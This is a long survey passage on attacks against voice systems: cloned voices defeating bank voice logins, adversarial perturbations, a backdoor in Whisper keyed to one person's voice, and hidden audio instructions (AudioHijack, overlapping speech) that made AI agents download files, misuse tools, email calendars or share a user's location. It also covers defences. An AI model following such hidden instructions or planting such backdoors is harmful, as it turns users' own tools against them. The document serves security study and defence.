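Banks still use voice logins. The UK Financial Ombudsman Service's decision *DRN 6253088*, on a customer's complaint, records that Halifax offered voice recognition to eligible customers in November 2025. According to its *Voice ID* page, Ulster Bank offers telephone customers a voice check instead of a password, and the system recognises them during ordinary conversation with staff, without a set phrase. An attacker would therefore need to reply in the cloned voice in real time, which is harder than playing one prepared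 sentence but possible with voice conversion.

Fidelity, a US investment company, assures customers that their voice print "cannot be duplicated or used elsewhere". Even if nobody can copy the stored voice print, an attacker only needs cloned speech that matches it closely enough.

Some large suppliers have stopped selling voice biometrics. Amazon stopped taking new customers for Amazon Connect Voice ID in May 2025 and set 20 May 2026 as the end of support, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*. Mitchell (2025), in *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating*, reports that Google removed its speaker identification product from its website two months after Amazon's announcement. These departures are weak evidence that cloning has defeated voice biometrics, because a consultant blamed Amazon's exit partly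 on too little investment, and Amazon referred its customers to another voice biometrics company.

Other banks are adding checks that don't depend on the voice. According to American Banker's *Chase adds login step to fight Face ID spoofing, AI deepfakes*, Chase has begun to introduce passkeys (cryptographic keys stored on the customer's device) and is working on ways to detect fake voices on incoming calls. Some suppliers now check the voice throughout the call. Biometric Update's *Deepfake detection evolving beyond onboarding into continuous financial trust* describes a product meant to detect a synthetic voice that takes over after the login.

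### What NIST's guidelines say

NIST prohibits voice authentication in its current guidelines for logging in to federal services, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025): "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." That version was still the latest in July 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. The guidelines don't bind private banks, but a bank that relies on voice should be able to explain why it disagrees.

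NIST allows other biometrics, such as fingerprints, only in combination with a physical authenticator, such as a device that holds a cryptographic key. The biometric system must wrongly match no more than one in 10,000 impostors who make no effort to imitate anyone. Hong and colleagues used this limit for their voice model, which still accepted between 43% and 83% of clones. For deliberate fakes, NIST recommends a separate test in which the system accepts fewer than 7%.

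The guidelines also restrict guessing. A biometric system may allow five consecutive failures, or ten if it detects fakes well enough, before it imposes delays. This limit does little against a cloned voice that usually works on the first try.

### Training a private copy of the login system

If someone nearby might recognise the victim's voice, or a clone might fail the speaker check, an attacker can instead add a perturbation to another recording, such as their own speech. The aim is for the recording to still sound like the original speaker to people, while the login system identifies it as the victim's.

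FakeBob, which appeared in 2021, estimates the gradient g from the target's similarity scores. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems*, give the general form of the update as

x_(n+1) = Clip(x_n + η · sign(g)),

where η is the size of each step and Clip keeps the total change within a limit. Kamel and colleagues list a success rate of 90.5% for FakeBob on an older type of speaker model, with thousands of queries per recording. When Zheng and colleagues tried it on three commercial services, it almost always failed.

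Parrot training lets an attacker avoid querying the target system. The attacker clones the victim's voice from a short clip and uses the clone to produce many new sentences. They train a surrogate model to recognise the victim, using these sentences and other people's speech. They then compute the perturbation on the surrogate and hope that it transfers to the target system.

A surrogate trained on only a few seconds of speech might learn the few words in the recording, or the sound of the room, instead of the voice. An attacker can use a cloned voice to generate sentences with different words, but these sentences share traces of the synthesiser, so the surrogate might learn to recognise the cloning software instead.

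| | FakeBob | Parrot training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recording of the victim | Not needed | A short clip |
| Queries to the target | Thousands | None |
| What the target must reveal | Similarity scores | Nothing |
| What can stop it | Hidden scores, lockouts or a model update | Poor transfer, which the attacker discovers only on the live attempt |

Attacks may transfer more easily to voice login systems than to speech recognisers because a login depends on a single score. Kamel and colleagues describe a related 2023 attack, QFA2SR, which used several surrogate speaker models without querying the target. It succeeded up to 89.3% of the time on commercial services, including Microsoft's. The surrogates took substantial resources to train, and the best result is a poor predictor of success in a single attempt on an unfamiliar service.

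### A person's voice as the trigger for a backdoor

Cloned speech can also help an attacker plant a backdoor, a hidden rule trained into a model, in a speech recogniser before anyone uses it. GhostWord's backdoor responds to a trigger sound that the attacker has to play near the microphone. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a particular person's ordinary voice as the trigger, so the attacker needs no access to that person's microphone, calls or recordings once the model is in use.

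Attackers need a chance to fine-tune the model. An insider, a dishonest supplier, or someone who distributes an altered copy of a public model could have one. Attackers also need recordings of the person they want to target. In their main experiment, Krčo and colleagues used two minutes of real speech by the actor Judi Dench and 18 minutes of cloned speech.

The training has two phases. A recogniser normally learns to produce the same text whoever is speaking, so the first phase makes it pay more attention to the speaker. It minimises

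L_transcript + λ · L_speaker,

where L_transcript penalises wrong words and L_speaker penalises confusing the 251 people in the training data with one another. In the second phase, the model trains on the target's speech with the transcripts the attacker wants, mixed with other people's speech and accurate transcripts.

Whisper-medium then wrote "I am hacked" for 90.2% of the real recordings of Dench that it hadn't seen in training, and for 1.7% of comparable recordings of other people. Without cloned speech in the training data, the figure for Dench was 72.6%. This suggests that a model can learn to recognise a real voice from cloned speech, which parrot training also relies on. The evidence is limited because each figure averages only three training runs, and the runs with cloned speech varied widely. Measurements inside the model also showed separate clusters for Dench's real speech and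 the clones, so the model could distinguish them.

Of the five voices tested on this model, Dench's worked best for the attacker. For the other four actors, the backdoor worked on between 49.9% and 67.7% of recordings. The wrong person could also trigger it: 10.9% of recordings from the speakers who sounded most like Naomi Watts set off Watts's backdoor. Limiting Dench's speech to telephone frequencies cut the success rate to 53.2% on average, but results varied so much between runs that this average means little.

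A model that wrote the same sentence every time would soon attract attention. Krčo and colleagues also trained Whisper to reverse the meaning of the target's sentences by adding or removing a "not". This attack succeeded on 35.0% of suitable recordings, but on only 12.6% without the first phase, probably because the task depends on the meaning of the sentence as well as the identity of the speaker.

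In another test, the recogniser added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to the target's words and passed the transcript to an AI agent in a simulated bank. The paper's abstract reports rates of 96.9% for adding the request and up to 87.5% for carrying it out, but these don't match the detailed results. In those results, Whisper-medium added the request 93.2% of the time. Of the transcripts that contained it, Claude Haiku acted on 47.9%, GPT-4o on 57.3%, Claude Sonnet on 70.8% and Claude Opus on 82.3%. Together, these rates imply a transfer for roughly 45% to 77% of the target's recordings. When the recogniser was Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, an audio language model, it added the request only 77.4% of the time, but GPT-4o then carried it out 94.8% of the time. The agents had little basis for refusing, because the request reached them as part of the user's own message.

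An operator who tests the model with the voices of its own staff would probably never trigger the backdoor. The damage to ordinary transcription is easier to notice, since the first backdoored Whisper's word error rate on one multilingual collection rose from 6.7% to 13.2%. Comparing the backdoored model's transcripts with those of a clean copy would reveal an added request only if the comparison included the target's speech.

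Further fine-tuning on clean data removed the backdoor from Whisper-medium almost completely, even without recordings of the target, and at most 2.3% of recordings still triggered it. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, training on one clean collection lowered the success rate, averaged over two voices, only from 46.5% to 32.5%. The attack on Whisper is therefore mainly a threat to operators who use a model exactly as they received it. They can avoid much of the risk by getting the model from its original developer and checking that the file is unaltered.

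### The profile

| Question | Cloned voice at a login | Perturbation from parrot training | Backdoor tied to a voice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What does the attacker want? | A false identity | A false identity, without sounding like the victim | A false transcript or an action whenever the victim speaks |
| Who is the attacker? | A caller, or someone near the device | The same | An insider, a model supplier or someone who distributes altered models |
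| Where does the sound enter? | A phone call, the air or a file | The same, if the perturbation survives the route | The victim supplies it by speaking normally |
| What does the attacker know? | What the login asks the caller to say, and the victim's voice from seconds to half an hour of speech | A short clip of the victim and speaker models that resemble the target | The model's weights and about two minutes of the victim's speech |
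| How many attempts are possible? | Unlimited versions in private; often only a few live attempts | The same | Unlimited tests before delivery; then every sentence the victim speaks |
| Who must not notice? | The bank's staff, its detector and anyone who knows the victim | The login system's detector and anyone who would notice the noise | Whoever tests the model or reads the victim's transcripts |
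| What does it cost? | From under a dollar to about $645 per voice | A clone, plus the training of a surrogate | A clone, fine-tuning and access to the model before delivery |

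## Hidden instructions to audio language models and voice agents

When someone asks an audio language model to summarize a recording, the request is an instruction and the recording is data. In auditory prompt injection, a third party hides an instruction in the data, and the model follows it. *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) described this attacker and gave early examples. The attacker emails the user an audio clip or puts one on a website, and the user gives it to the chatbot. The attacker can't see or change what the user asks, and the chatbot doesn't need internet access.

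### One channel for data and instructions

A speech recogniser only produces a transcript, so the most an attacker can do is falsify it. An audio language model also responds to the words and may act on them. In their survey of voice agents, *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out that hearing a sound correctly doesn't establish who made it, whether that person was talking to the agent, or whether they have the authority to instruct it. If a user plays a voicemail in which the caller says "open the back door", the agent could transcribe the words perfectly and still wrongly follow the caller's instruction.

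But audio language models are also harder to attack in one way, because their replies depend on the user's request as well as the sound, whereas a recogniser's output depends only on the sound. A perturbation that works when the user asks for a summary may fail when the user asks for a translation.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues first tried simply adding a spoken instruction to a recording. This failed on PandaGPT, an early open chatbot that accepted audio, because nobody had trained it to follow speech. They then used the chatbot's weights to compute a perturbation δ that minimises

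L(M(x + δ, u), y*),

where M is the model, x the recording, u a question the user might plausibly ask, and y* the reply the attacker wants. One clip made PandaGPT answer a question about a sound with a phishing message.

Another clip made PandaGPT say in its first reply that it would follow an instruction to mention Italy, and it kept mentioning Italy in later replies. This works because a chatbot processes the whole conversation again before each reply, and it tends to follow an instruction that it has already said it will follow. But the user could read that statement in the first reply. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also put no limit on how audible the perturbation was, and they gave examples rather than success rates.

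In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) used the weights of Qwen2-Audio to compute two- and four-second noises that made the model write commands such as "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events". Every noise worked in all ten attempts, even at a peak amplitude of 1% of the maximum. But the audio contained only the noise, so the attacker didn't have to compete with a user's request. The model also only wrote the commands and wasn't connected to a calendar.

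### Three problems and how AudioHijack solves them

AudioHijack (Chen et al., April 2026) is designed to work when a user is present and has made their own request. Like the attack on PandaGPT, it requires the model's weights and controls the start of the reply. If the reply begins by agreeing to download a file, the most likely continuation is a call to the download tool.

The first problem is that in models that use discrete audio tokens, a slight change to the sound usually leaves every token the same, so the attacker can't tell whether the change was in the right direction. For example, if a codebook had entries at 0 and 1, frames at 0.40 and 0.45 would both get the entry at 0.

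AudioHijack calculates its gradients as if the quantiser had blended the entries, with more weight on the closer ones. With one possible weighting, moving the frame from 0.40 to 0.45 raises the second entry's share from 12% to 27%, so the attacker can see that the frame is approaching the boundary. The model still receives ordinary tokens, which keeps the calculation close to real use.

The second problem is that the attacker does not know what the user will request. Chen and colleagues computed each sound with 100 different requests, in text and speech, and tested it with 100 new ones. They also measured attention, the weight a language model gives to each part of its input when choosing the next piece of text. In failed attacks, the user's request tended to receive more attention than the altered audio, so AudioHijack adds a penalty whenever the audio receives too little.

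On Voxtral Mini, a small open model from Mistral, sounds computed for a single pair of requests worked with other requests 18% to 65% of the time. When the sounds were computed for many requests, the rate stayed above 77%. The attention penalty added 11 to 33 percentage points for single-pair sounds but only 1 to 14 for many-request sounds, so most of the improvement came from the variety of requests.

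The third problem is that the user may hear the perturbation, so AudioHijack disguises it as echoes. It splits the recording into frames of about 0.2 seconds and convolves each with its own short filter, starting from the measured response of a real room. The whole calculation minimises

the average over many requests u of L(M(x′, u), y*) + α · ‖x′ − x ∗ h₀‖ + β · max(κ − W, 0),

where x′ is the altered recording, h₀ the real room's response, W the share of attention that the audio gets, and κ the least that the attacker will accept. The middle term keeps the result close to what the recording would sound like in that room.

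The average signal-to-noise ratio was 29 to 30 dB, compared with 22 to 27 dB for the better of two attacks that added noise. But Chen and colleagues compared each altered recording with a version that already had the room's echo, so the ratio doesn't count the echo as a change. They call the result imperceptible based on such measurements, without a listening test. A listener may well accept a slight echo in a podcast as normal, but someone who knows the original could notice it.

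### What the 79% to 96% covers

Chen and colleagues tested 13 open models and report average success rates of 79% to 96%. Both ends of that range come from tests of unauthorised tool use on the three models that supported tools. In those tests, the attacker wanted a web search, a file download, or a look at the user's calendar followed by an email to the attacker. The target reply was either the exact machine-readable tool call or a sentence agreeing to the action:

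| Action and form of the target reply | Ultravox | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral Mini | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web search, tool call | 99% | 92% | 96% | 96% |
| Web search, sentence | 100% | 91% | 91% | 94% |
| File download, tool call | 100% | 83% | 95% | 93% |
| File download, sentence | 86% | 78% | 89% | 84% |
| Calendar sent by email, sentence | 95% | 83% | 59% | 79% |

Chen and colleagues think models are more vulnerable to machine-readable targets because their training overemphasizes structured output. A simpler explanation is that the model must get another step right after producing a sentence, but not after producing a complete tool call. Voxtral Mini did worst on the last task because it often asked the user for confirmation before sending the email.

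The other five kinds of misbehaviour were claiming to be unable to hear, refusing the request, stating something false, giving the user a phishing link and adopting a new persona. Across all 13 models, attacks aimed at these succeeded 84% to 94% of the time on average. Two of the models sometimes corrected a false statement later in the same reply, so a successful attack of that kind didn't always mislead the user.

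SpeechGPT, an early token-based model, was the exception. The attacker's text appeared in 23% to 57% of its replies, and the misbehaviour followed in only 15% to 42%. Its codebook has 1,000 audio tokens, while those of two other token-based models have more than 16,300. Chen and colleagues conclude that a small codebook gives the attacker too few combinations to search. Each token would also cover a wider range of sounds, so a faint change would be less likely to produce a different token. But SpeechGPT differs from the newer models in other ways, and nobody has tested the same model with codebooks of different sizes.

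Chen told IEEE Spectrum that computing a sound takes half an hour, according to *Voice AI Systems Are Vulnerable to Hidden Audio Attacks* (2026), AI Nexus Daily's repost of the magazine's article. That matches the paper's figure of 32 minutes for the smallest model and a one-minute recording, on two data-centre graphics cards. A ten-minute recording took 107 minutes. At the $2 an hour per card assumed earlier, the two runs would cost about $2 and $7.

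The attack also succeeds less often in longer recordings. When Chen and colleagues altered 15 seconds of a clip, the attack succeeded 97% of the time in a one-minute clip but 58% of the time in a ten-minute clip. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip raised the rate to 89%. An attacker who hides an instruction in an hour-long podcast would probably need to alter more of it, but the researchers couldn't test this because their graphics cards didn't have enough memory.

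### Mistral's and Microsoft's hosted models

Chen and colleagues then attacked three models that Mistral and Microsoft offer through APIs. Two were hosted versions of models whose weights the researchers had. The third, Voxtral Small, uses the same audio encoder as Voxtral Mini but a different, much larger language model.

| Misbehaviour | Microsoft Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral Voxtral Mini | Mistral Voxtral Small |
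| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claims to be unable to hear | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States something false | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Gives a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopts a new persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

These percentages are high partly because the researchers sent only sounds that had already succeeded on their own copies. They used 50 successful trials for each misbehaviour. On the local Voxtral Mini, the five tool attacks worked 86% of the time on average. If every attempt that failed locally had also failed on the hosted version, the rate without this selection would be about 56% (0.86 × 0.65). An attacker can test sounds beforehand and discard those that fail, but can't choose what the victim will ask.

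The results for Voxtral Small are the most worrying for operators who use a model with secret weights. They suggest that an attack can transfer through a shared audio encoder alone, at least when the target is a general behaviour. Attacks that needed an exact phishing link rarely produced one. Chen told IEEE Spectrum that closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are much harder to attack but often contain open components, which the team is now studying.

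The researchers call these models commercial voice agents, but they sent files to the models through an API and defined the tools themselves. They didn't test a finished product or play the sounds through a loudspeaker. Bagdasaryan told the magazine that compression and other processing could weaken the attack in practice, but CodecAttack has shown that an attacker can prepare for compression. Chen said that the sounds had been inserted into a live voice chat in newer, unpublished experiments.

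Chen and colleagues reported the vulnerabilities to Microsoft and Mistral. Mistral didn't reply to IEEE Spectrum's request for comment. Microsoft thanked the researchers and said the study had used "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself", whereas developers usually build models into applications, where they can add protection. Futurism's *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos* treats this answer as a reason to think twice before connecting anything important to Microsoft's voice models. Microsoft is right that the tests left out any checks an application might add. But its answer leaves those checks to each developer, and the obvious one, a warning in the model's instructions, barely helped in the researchers' tests.

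### A second voice under the user's

An attacker without access to the model's weights can speak to the agent while the user is speaking. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection* (2025) studied instructions in background or overlapping speech. In *Piggybacking on Perception* (July 2026), Mingxiao Liu and colleagues introduced a benchmark for attacks that use overlapping speech. Their attacker does not know the model's weights, its instructions or how it calls tools, and can only add sound to the room.

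This attack succeeds because the model understands speech well. A spoken instruction had no effect on PandaGPT in 2023, but newer models can follow a voice that is partly drowned out by another. The attacker amplifies the voice giving the command and fits it into the few seconds when the agent is listening. The command starts with a phrase to make it sound like the agent's next task. Phrases implying that the previous task was finished worked best, succeeding 60.8% of the time, while those imitating the model's own reasoning succeeded 19.7% of the time.

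The attacker also has to keep the user from understanding the command. The researchers tried ten disguises, including ultrasound, distortions that make speech sound like noise, very fast speech, dialects and foreign languages. They digitally mixed synthetic user requests with synthetic attacks and sent the audio to 11 models, with 200 trials for each model and disguise. They simulated the tools and used another AI model, Qwen-Max, to judge whose instruction the agent had followed.

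On average, the models followed the attacker in 49.4% of trials. Gemini 3 Pro did so most often, at 69.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite least often, at 27.0%. But Flash-Lite carried out only 42% of ordinary requests when there was no attack, so it resisted partly because it follows few instructions from anyone. Dividing the attacker's success rate by the model's normal success rate gives a rough correction:

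| Model | User's request carried out, no attack | Attacker's request carried out | Attacker's rate divided by normal rate | User's request carried out under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.0% | 69.1% | 0.74 | 41.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.5% | 50.5% | 0.77 | 23.2% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 83.0% | 49.6% | 0.60 | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 93.5% | 45.1% | 0.48 | 34.6% |
| MiniCPM-o | 61.5% | 32.9% | 0.53 | 16.9% |
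| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 42.0% | 27.0% | 0.64 | 10.1% |

By this measure, Flash-Lite is about as vulnerable as GPT-4o Audio. The researchers suggest that stronger models are more sensitive to hidden instructions, but Qwen3-Omni-Flash handled ordinary requests as well as Gemini 3 Pro did and followed the attacker much less often. A more capable model therefore isn't necessarily more vulnerable. Newer models have since replaced several of those in the table, so the ranking is out of date.

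With one high-frequency disguise, Gemini 3 Pro followed the attacker's request in 86.5% of trials and the user's in 51%. These rates add up to 137.5%, so it must have followed both requests in at least 37.5% of trials. A user who gets the expected answer has less reason to suspect that anything else happened.

Success rates varied far more between disguises than between models. DolphinAttack worked 81.6% of the time, commands in a foreign language 72.4%, and whispered commands 5.8%. The DolphinAttack figure is hard to interpret because the attack needs a real microphone to turn ultrasound into speech, and a digital mixture doesn't pass through one. The paper describes no simulated microphone, so the 81.6% shouldn't count as evidence about ultrasound played in a room.

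### From digital mixtures to real rooms

All the rates in the table, including the 49.4% average and Gemini 3 Pro's 69.1%, come from digital mixtures. The researchers ran separate tests with loudspeakers and microphones. In one, with the loudspeaker half a metre from the device, the average success rate fell from 69% when the loudspeaker was directly in front to 28% when it was at a right angle.

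The drop could be steeper in a real attack. The loudspeaker played the user's speech and the attack together, so moving it changed both. A real user would still be talking straight into the phone while the attacker's voice arrived from the side.

Success also generally fell with distance, most of all for the inaudible commands. For foreign-language commands, the researchers report results at 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres on three further models, which they don't name. The attack worked in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and distance, including two of the three at 5 metres. This shows that the attack can work from across a room, but the results don't establish a maximum range, because they are single cases and the attack failed on one model at 3 metres but worked on it at 4 and 5.

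The attacker doesn't need precise timing either. In the digital mixtures, the attack's success rate stayed level or rose as it overlapped with more of the user's speech. But when the attack covered more than three-quarters of the user's words, the agent often completed less than 20% of the user's requests. The user would then probably repeat the request and might check what the agent had done.

To test whether people would notice the hidden commands, the researchers recruited 20 volunteers aged 20 to 40 from their own laboratory. Each volunteer asked the Doubao AI assistant on a phone to check the weather and plan a route, while the researchers played the commands without telling them when. The tests took place indoors and outdoors and produced 600 judgements.

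The inaudible commands succeeded about 60% of the time, and few volunteers noticed them. Playing them required a signal generator, an amplifier and an ultrasonic loudspeaker, which would be conspicuous in a café. Volunteers often noticed the distorted commands, which contained sudden noises. When commands were disguised with a dialect or something similar, volunteers tended to hear a voice but not understand it. This hides the command only if nobody nearby speaks the dialect, though an unfamiliar voice would not stand out in a busy place.

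The researchers reported their findings to the teams behind Doubao and Qwen, among others, but don't say that either company confirmed or fixed the problem.

### What an agent may do without asking

Wang and colleagues distinguish assistants that mainly talk, those that use personal data and online services, those that control devices, and those that operate robots or machinery. The same hidden instruction could make an assistant that mainly talks give a false answer and make one that controls devices open a door.

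The best evidence about a product on sale comes from a case study of the Doubao phone, in which researchers hid a high-frequency command under an ordinary request about the weather and a route. The assistant opened a map app, started sharing the user's live location and texted the link to the attacker. The researchers report no request for confirmation. This is one case on one phone, but it involved real apps and a real message, unlike the simulated tools in the benchmark.

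Those simulated tools could switch off a burglar alarm, remove a bank's transfer limit and send out secret access keys. The models used them, so nothing in the models reliably stopped such actions, but this doesn't show that any bank lets a voice agent change a transfer limit without further checks. Neither this benchmark nor the AudioHijack experiments show which actions most current products carry out without confirmation, so an operator has to check each tool.

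Permissions that seem harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination. AudioHijack used permission to read the user's calendar, then permission to send email, to send the user's appointments to a stranger. Voxtral Mini tended to ask first, which prevented some of these emails, but the application could protect users more reliably by requiring confirmation every time.

Memory can extend the harm beyond one conversation. Wang and colleagues describe CarMem, an in-car assistant that stores drivers' preferences and retrieves them in later sessions. If such a system saved an attacker's sentence as the driver's preference, the sentence could influence replies long afterward, and a recording of the later conversation would contain no trace of the attack.

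### The profile

| Question | AudioHijack | Overlapping speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What does the attacker want? | A chosen reply or an unauthorised action | An unauthorised action |
| Who is the attacker? | A third party who supplies a recording, or possibly a participant in a meeting | A third party near the user |
| Where does the sound enter? | A file or stream that the user or the agent passes to the model | The air, while the user is talking to the agent; in tests, from up to 5 m |
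| What does the attacker know? | The weights of the model, or of one with the same audio encoder, but not the user's request | Roughly what tools the agent has; neither the weights nor the user's request |
| How many attempts are possible? | Unlimited rehearsals on a private copy; then one attempt whenever someone submits the recording | Rehearsals on the same product; live attempts until the user becomes suspicious |
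| Who must not notice? | Anyone who plays the recording or reads the reply, or nobody if an agent fetches the file and acts alone | The user and bystanders, who may hear a voice but must not understand it |
| What does it cost? | About half an hour to two hours of computing per sound, or $2 to $7 at the assumed price | Synthetic speech and a loudspeaker; special equipment for ultrasound |

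## Choosing defences by what they demand of the attacker

A defence is useful if it adds a requirement that the attacker in the threat model can't meet. Forcing an attacker to use a louder perturbation may protect a smart speaker in a quiet kitchen, where someone could hear the attack, but it doesn't protect an agent that fetches audio files nobody will listen to. The choice also depends on how much the defence degrades the system for honest users and how well it works against an adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence and designs the attack around it.

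### Comparing a recording with a distorted copy

A small distortion often breaks a perturbation, while ordinary speech keeps its transcript. *WaveGuard* (2021) uses this difference to detect attacks. The recogniser C transcribes both the incoming recording x and a distorted copy g(x), and the system raises an alarm if

d(C(x), C(g(x))) > τ,

where d measures how many characters differ and τ is the threshold. In one example, the recogniser transcribed an altered recording as "hey google". After four of the five distortions tested, it wrote what the speaker had really said, "this is no place for you".

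The three simple distortions round the sample values, lower the sampling rate and raise it again, and weaken very low and very high frequencies. The other two rebuild the speech from a compact description. Mel inversion computes a mel spectrogram, which discards the phase, and estimates a new waveform from it. Linear predictive coding models how the vocal tract shapes a sound and resynthesises the speech from that model.

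Such detectors are usually scored by the area under the curve, which is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign recording. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Against four attacks from 2018 and 2019, all five distortions scored between 0.91 and 1.00. Universal perturbations were the hardest to detect, because they garble the original words instead of replacing them with an unrelated sentence. For honest users, the detector adds a second transcription, which can run in parallel, and up to 0.8 seconds to distort the audio on an ordinary processor.

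An adaptive attacker looks for a perturbation that produces the target text t in both versions, by minimising

ℓ(x + δ, t) + ℓ(g(x + δ), t), with |δ| ≤ ε.

The researchers ran this attack on DeepSpeech with full knowledge of the defence and raised the limit ε until detection failed:

| Distortion | Area under the curve, ordinary attack | Area under the curve, adaptive attack | Peak of the adaptive perturbation, below the speech |
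| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | | 45 dB |
| Weakening low and high frequencies | 1.00 | 0.45 | 44 dB |
| Rounding | 0.99 | 0.11 | 37 dB |
| Changing the sampling rate | 1.00 | 0.31 | 33 dB |
| Linear predictive coding | 1.00 | 0.21 | 17 dB |
| Mel inversion | 1.00 | 0.48 | 15 dB |

A value below 0.5 means the attacks changed less under distortion than benign recordings did. Filtering made the attack almost no harder. Mel inversion required the attacker to use about 30 times the amplitude, and it still scored 0.97 when the perturbation was 29 dB below the speech. At 15 dB below the speech, a listener would probably notice the noise.

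Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *Dompteur*, also made attacks more audible by removing the sounds people can't hear from a recording before the recogniser processed it. They reported that an attack that hid its perturbation in those sounds produced no working examples. An adaptive attacker could still succeed, but listeners clearly heard the changes.

Neither defence helps when the attacker sends real speech, because slight changes to the audio don't alter the transcript of a replayed command, a cloned voice or an instruction sent by ultrasound. Ultrasound attacks need a fix at the microphone.

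WaveGuard also did badly against AudioHijack, which hides instructions for audio language models in slight echoes. Because these models can word the same answer in different ways, Chen and colleagues compared the probabilities of the next pieces of text instead of the characters. All four distortions they tried scored below 0.6. Chen and colleagues suggest that the distortions don't remove the echo-like changes and that the probabilities are too unstable to compare. They didn't try mel inversion, which had held up best in 2021, so their result doesn't rule out every version of WaveGuard.

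### Training on attacks and cleaning the input

Adversarial training adds attacks to the training data, with the correct transcripts. It looks for weights θ that minimise

the average over recordings x of max ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where y is the correct transcript. The model thus practises on the worst small changes that the training software can find. The operator has to generate these attacks and retrain every model, as Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, point out.

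Purification leaves the model alone and cleans each recording first. A diffusion-based purifier such as AudioPure mixes the recording with random noise ε,

x_noisy = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε,

where a number a closer to 1 means less noise. A network trained to remove noise then reconstructs the speech. When Bai and colleagues skipped the reconstruction in a test on speaker verification, the error rates under attack were almost the same, so the added noise accounts for most of the protection. Their own purifier predicts a suitable noise for each recording and takes about 0.14 seconds for ten seconds of speech. They report that it compared well with other purifiers, including against attackers who knew about it.

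AudioPure handled single-word commands, and the later WavePurifier extended the idea to longer speech, according to *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026). Most purifiers treat every recording with the same strength, whether or not it looks suspicious. Attackers can use purification too. *De-AntiFake* (2025) examines it as a way to remove the perturbations that some people add to their recordings to prevent voice cloning.

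In 2026, Liao and colleagues tested both kinds of defence on Whisper small. Their feature-vocoder attack changes a learned description of the speech and generates a new waveform from it. PGD and VMI-FGSM instead add a perturbation to the existing waveform, and VMI-FGSM is designed to transfer between models. The table gives word error rates in English, so a high number means the attack succeeded.

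| Defence | No attack | PGD | VMI-FGSM | Muting clip | Feature-vocoder attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.8% | 61.1% | 78.8% | 99.5% | 75.4% |
| Adversarial training, four versions | 5.7–5.9% | 8.1–9.8% | 30.3–39.1% | 5.9–6.1% | 67.2–71.3% |
| Low-pass filter | 6.5% | 16.3% | 42.0% | 7.5% | 68.4% |
| WaveGuard | 6.8% | 15.5% | 55.4% | 7.6% | 57.0% |
| AudioPure | 6.2% | 8.4% | 42.4% | 6.8% | 70.9% |
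| Vote over noisy copies | 4.8% | 45.6% | 78.3% | 79.5% | 78.6% |

Adversarial training and AudioPure almost eliminated the effect of PGD and the muting clip, but Liao and colleagues computed every attack on undefended Whisper. The results therefore show only that these old perturbations stop working on a defended model. Liao and colleagues did not test what would happen if an attacker computed a new muting clip for that model.

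The feature-vocoder attack didn't take the defences into account either, and it still caused errors in more than half the words. Adversarial training had prepared the model for small changes to individual samples, but the vocoder produces a new waveform. Because that waveform still sounds like speech, a purifier is unlikely to remove it. The attack is untargeted, so these results don't show that it could plant a chosen command. The WaveGuard figure measures transcription errors, so it doesn't show how often WaveGuard would have raised an alarm.

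Most of these defences make transcripts slightly worse for honest users. WaveGuard's distortions raised the error rate on unaltered English speech from 4.8% to 6.8%, about 40% more errors. In Chinese, AudioPure apparently raised the character error rate from 6.3% to 27.7%. The 27.7% may be a mistake, because the same table lists only 6.0% for recordings that contain a muting clip.

A speech denoiser is not a safe substitute for a purifier. Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, made four open denoisers output gibberish by adding noise that listeners could barely detect. The attacker needs the denoiser's weights and about an hour of computing for each recording. The attacks didn't transfer to other denoisers, and attempts to make a denoiser output a chosen sentence didn't convince listeners. Adding random noise to the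 recording gave moderate protection. An operator who adds an open denoiser to a safety-critical system still gives attackers another model to attack.

### Guarantees that cover only tiny changes

The defences so far may fail against the next attack. Randomised smoothing instead gives a mathematical guarantee. The system adds random noise to many copies of a recording, classifies each one and returns the most common answer. If that answer comes up with a probability of at least p, no perturbation smaller than

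R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Here σ is the noise level, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and R limits the square root of the perturbation's summed squares. If 84% of the copies agree, R is about σ, and if 97.7% agree, it is about 2σ.

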